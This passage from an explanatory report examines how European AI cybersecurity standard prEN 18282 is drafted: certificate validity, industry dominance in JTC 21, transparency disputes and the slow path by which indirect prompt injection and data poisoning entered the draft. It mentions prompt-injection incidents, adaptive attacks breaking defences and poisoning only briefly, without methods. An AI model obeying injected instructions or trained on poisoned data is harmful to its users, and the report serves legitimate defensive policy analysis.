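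The date should matter more on an AI system's certificate than on an ordinary one. An EUCC certificate can last up to five years, but Gemini 4 Argon lost its perfect score as soon as the attacker used a newer model. For systems that read strangers' text, a certification body could set a much shorter period or require new tests whenever a clearly stronger attacking model comes out. That would be expensive for small providers, though repeating a test with automated attacks costs less than hiring specialists each time.

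Comparing certificates from different laboratories will remain difficult. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers do not release their adaptive attack programs, because criminals could misuse them. Each laboratory may therefore have to build its own, and a developer could get a better result by choosing the laboratory with the weakest program. Certification bodies could reduce this problem by giving approved laboratories confidential access to a common attack program and requiring them to run it alongside their own.

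## Who writes these standards, and what part does security research play?

Experts in a working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft security standard, and national standards bodies decide whether to adopt it. Company employees and consultants may make up more than half of the committee, though the figures conflict. Security researchers mostly influence the text from outside. Indirect prompt injection, for example, took a little over three years to get from a research paper to a definition in prEN 18282.

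### Who drafts and who votes

JTC 21 has five working groups. The fifth, "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems", is responsible for prEN 18282, and Danish Standards provides its secretariat. iTeh Standards' *WG 5* gives the group's remit as exploring the specific needs of AI systems in cybersecurity standardisation and developing relevant standards. CEN-CENELEC started the prEN 18282 project on 5 November 2024.

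An expert joins the working group through a national standards body such as DIN, which usually charges a membership fee. Members speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus on the text, which the national delegations later vote on. Each national body has a "mirror committee" that agrees on a position, and the head of delegation has to present it even if they disagree. DIN's mirror committee for the security draft is called "Applications".

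Large companies can take part in several countries at once. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an expert who saw people from seven countries support the same view and then realised that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They could not change a national position on their own, but they could help shape it beforehand.

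Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers, who explain the law and point out problems but have no vote. Five belong to the AI Office unit that supervises the Act, and one, who is less active, belongs to the cybersecurity unit. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) used to follow the drafting with them and still advises on the results. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission and JRC officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, how they fitted together and how detailed their technical requirements were.

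The Commission will use the same checklist for its final review. The checklist requires, among other things, that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. prEN 18282 probably lets providers choose their own pass marks, so it could have trouble meeting the first requirement.

The Commission does not mention ENISA in its account of these reviews, although a recital of the AI Act says the Commission should cooperate with the agency on AI security. ENISA's best-documented contribution remains its 2023 review of existing standards. The agency may also advise the working group in ways outsiders can't see.

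Four EU-funded organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, can take part without a vote. Their average EU funding ranges from €366,000 a year for ETUC, the trade union confederation, to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and must cover their work on standards in every subject. They may also issue formal opinions on drafts, but ETUC (2026) says that it rarely uses this right and that the right has "limited teeth". None of the four represents security researchers. Outside organisations can contribute technical material, as OWASP did for the security draft.

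### How large is industry's share?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants, and the committee's secretariat did not answer when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, or whom others described as involved. It found 143:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
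| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies make up 55 per cent of the experts counted. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300. It also relies on people advertising their committee work online.

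The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry had a majority and defended this as natural for highly technical documents. A year later, the Commission cited a survey launched by JTC 21 in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. CEN-CENELEC has not published a breakdown but says the committee has attracted the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation, which could be true whether or not industry has a majority.

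Part of the disagreement may come from how each side classifies consultants. If the survey counted them as independents, business would make up 38 per cent of the same 143 people instead of 55. Outsiders cannot check this because the survey results are on a platform open only to participants and a few officials. Both figures cover all of JTC 21. No one has published figures for the security working group, or for how many of the academics work on security rather than fields such as law or ethics.

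An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote anything, so headcounts may matter less than they seem to. In such a small group, a company that pays someone to attend every meeting has a great advantage, but one persistent researcher could also change a clause in a standard.

### From a research paper to a definition

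In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Over the next year, the attack appeared in two widely used public documents: OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and NIST's taxonomy. Its route into the European draft took longer:

| Date | Step | Months since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Research paper | 0 |
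| August 2023 | OWASP's list of risks | 6 |
| January 2024 | NIST's taxonomy | 11 |
| November 2024 | CEN-CENELEC starts the security project | 21 |
| February 2025 | Early version goes to the Commission and EU countries | 24 |
| November 2025 | The Commission and JTC 21's leaders have a draft to preview | 33 |
| May 2026 | Draft with the definition goes to public enquiry | 39 |
| January 2027 | Planned publication | 47 |

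The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI threats and defences led by van der Veer, is a likely link between the public lists and the committee. Researchers can contribute to it, and OWASP passed material on to the working group. But CEN-CENELEC gives no source for its definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection, as it does for many other terms, so it is unproven that these definitions came through the Exchange.

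The working group approved its early version only three months after the official start, which suggests that it had begun writing earlier. It then spent most of the next fifteen months on review and coordination. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the group had finished discussing with the other working groups how to keep their standards consistent. Faster writing would therefore have saved little time. It is unclear whether the early version already contained the definition.

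Data poisoning took much longer to reach the draft, which lists "causative attack" as another name for it. Researchers at Berkeley introduced that term in 2006. The definition comes, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so an international committee had already worked on it. European standard-writers aren't responsible for most of the twenty-year delay, because they had no AI law to support until recently.

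Attackers move faster than the standards process. An attacker exploited the flaw in Cline's AI bot eight days after a researcher disclosed it. Researchers found EchoLeak while the security draft was still being prepared. OWASP published its classification of attacks on AI agents too late for the January 2026 working documents.

A slow process does little harm to a definition. The one published in May 2026 fits both Greshake and colleagues' first examples and EchoLeak, though a definition does not oblige a provider to do anything. Delay does more harm to advice on defences. In October 2025, eight months after the draft standard went out for consultation, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested. If the draft recommended similar filters, the committee would have had to notice the study and reopen a text its members had already agreed on to correct that advice.

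### What researchers can offer, and what keeps them away

Committee members know how to write a requirement that an auditor can check, but they may not know whether the requirement would stop an attack. Souly and colleagues' experiments on data poisoning, for example, give a committee reason not to rely on a percentage limit for unverified data.

Researchers can also describe what an attacker knows and can do, and design tests that others can repeat. Some of this work reaches Europe through international standards. In late 2025, ISO and IEC were preparing a specification on red teaming for AI and another on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. However, prEN 18282 has no normative references, so a provider could comply with the current draft without using either specification.

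Taking part in standards work is slow and expensive. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs, and ETUC says only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Most experts whose views the Ada Lovelace Institute studied also saw prohibitive barriers for civil society, including the time required and the dominance of industry voices. A university security group with no budget for standards work would face much the same problems.

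Secrecy is another problem for researchers, who normally test an idea by showing it to colleagues. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved. A researcher who suspected that a proposed test was too weak could not post the clause online and invite others to defeat the test. Contributors also assign rights in their text to CEN and CENELEC and may reuse it only if doing so does not harm the sale of the standard.

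The work probably does little for an academic career either. The foreword to prEN 18282 names the working group but no authors, so a researcher who spends a year improving the clause on adversarial testing has no paper to show for it. They could publish one by breaking the defences that the finished standard recommends.

The EU pays some of the experts' costs. Its StandICT.eu programme funds experts who need support, and the programme's impact report includes a project on cybersecurity standardisation for AI and connected devices. Other grants help recruit experts from universities, small firms and civil society. This money makes it easier to attend meetings, but it does not make the drafts public or give researchers academic credit.

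The public enquiry is the main formal route for researchers outside the committee. ETUC explains that anyone from a CEN-CENELEC member country may comment, even without joining a national body. Researchers in the United States, where much of the work on prompt injection is done, would need a European colleague to submit their comments. The committee has also set strict time limits for dealing with comments, which favours suggested wording changes over evidence that a whole approach does not work.

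Bringing in more researchers would have a drawback, since slides published by the Council of the EU list the large number of experts new to standards drafting among JTC 21's difficulties. It might be more efficient to ask a few security researchers to attack the proposed tests early, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, than to invite them to two years of meetings.

### Private authors, public rules

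CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but a harmonised standard has legal effects once the Official Journal cites it. In the James Elliott case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated such standards as part of EU law and said that the Commission had to monitor their development in detail. Critics conclude that standard-setting should be as open as other EU rule-making.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients, much as it does for its own expert groups. In January 2025, the Commission had said it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail but still refused to apply its expert-group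 rules. Those rules bar members with conflicts of interest, so they would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

A security standard written without anyone who builds AI systems would probably be unusable, which is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts of interest. But that doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. On that point, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

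In November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked for more transparency but found no maladministration by the Commission. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and would review the substance of each standard before approving it. Her suggestions on transparency let the Commission decide how hard to press the standards bodies.

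Critics mostly worry about fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepts that a law can't contain every technical detail but objects to private organisations making decisions about rights. Much of cybersecurity is safer to delegate, including how to detect a poisoned dataset. But whoever decides how many manipulated CVs may get through screening software also decides how many honest applicants may lose an interview, and the companies that sell the software have an interest in that decision.

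How a standard defines risk can affect people's rights. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the definition in international AI standards would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. JTC 21's members disagreed strongly over this definition, and the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation. prEN 18282 still has its note about harm "to an organization", based on ISO/IEC 27000.

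The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes an alternative "twin track" in which the Commission would oversee the drafting of standards for digital laws. Public officials could then set the thresholds for acceptable harm. They would still need engineers to tell them what a test can measure, and many of those engineers work for companies already involved in standard-setting.

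### Free access, but only at the end

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and it refused. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law, and people should be able to read the law that applies to them without buying it.

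In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It says it must withhold these because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, the public is now entitled to see the quality management standard EN 18286, which the Official Journal cited in October 2026, but has to buy the security draft or rely on the free sample. Researchers would get free access to the security standard only when it was too late to correct the first edition.

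The Court may not have settled the matter. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. Someone could still argue in court that the public interest extends to these documents.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed new rules on standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that free online repositories would hold the standards developed under EU law. The proposal would also strengthen standards bodies' duties to involve academia, civil society and small firms, and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Prompt injection reached the security draft in less than four years. Parliament and the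 Council have yet to consider the proposal.

### The speed-up of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all committees, tried to speed up JTC 21 in autumn 2025. On 30 September, they barred it from registering new projects, except those the Commission had requested, until it had finished the enquiries on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. In mid-October, they allowed members to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. They also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave their final comments.

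The small drafting groups caused the most anger. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), the leaders of several AI standards projects wrote that handing the drafts to "handpicked experts" broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. They had reason to object, since a small group of regular attendees is likely to favour organisations that can pay for regular attendance. In response to such concerns, CEN and CENELEC said the measures were exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the working groups and the public could still comment. JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan to address the experts' concerns.

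The security draft was probably not among the six. CEN and CENELEC did not name them, but CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) says they cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and the security group had a text ready for preview by November. Skipping the formal vote matters more for security, because researchers' objections can then be put off until the second edition.

The pause on new projects received less attention, but it could also slow the response to new attacks. For example, JTC 21 could not register a project for a separate European standard on securing AI agents until the enquiries were over, unless the Commission had asked for one. The pause lets the committee concentrate on work that is already late. In the meantime, researchers can publish new attacks and defences through OWASP or ETSI, but these publications would not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard.
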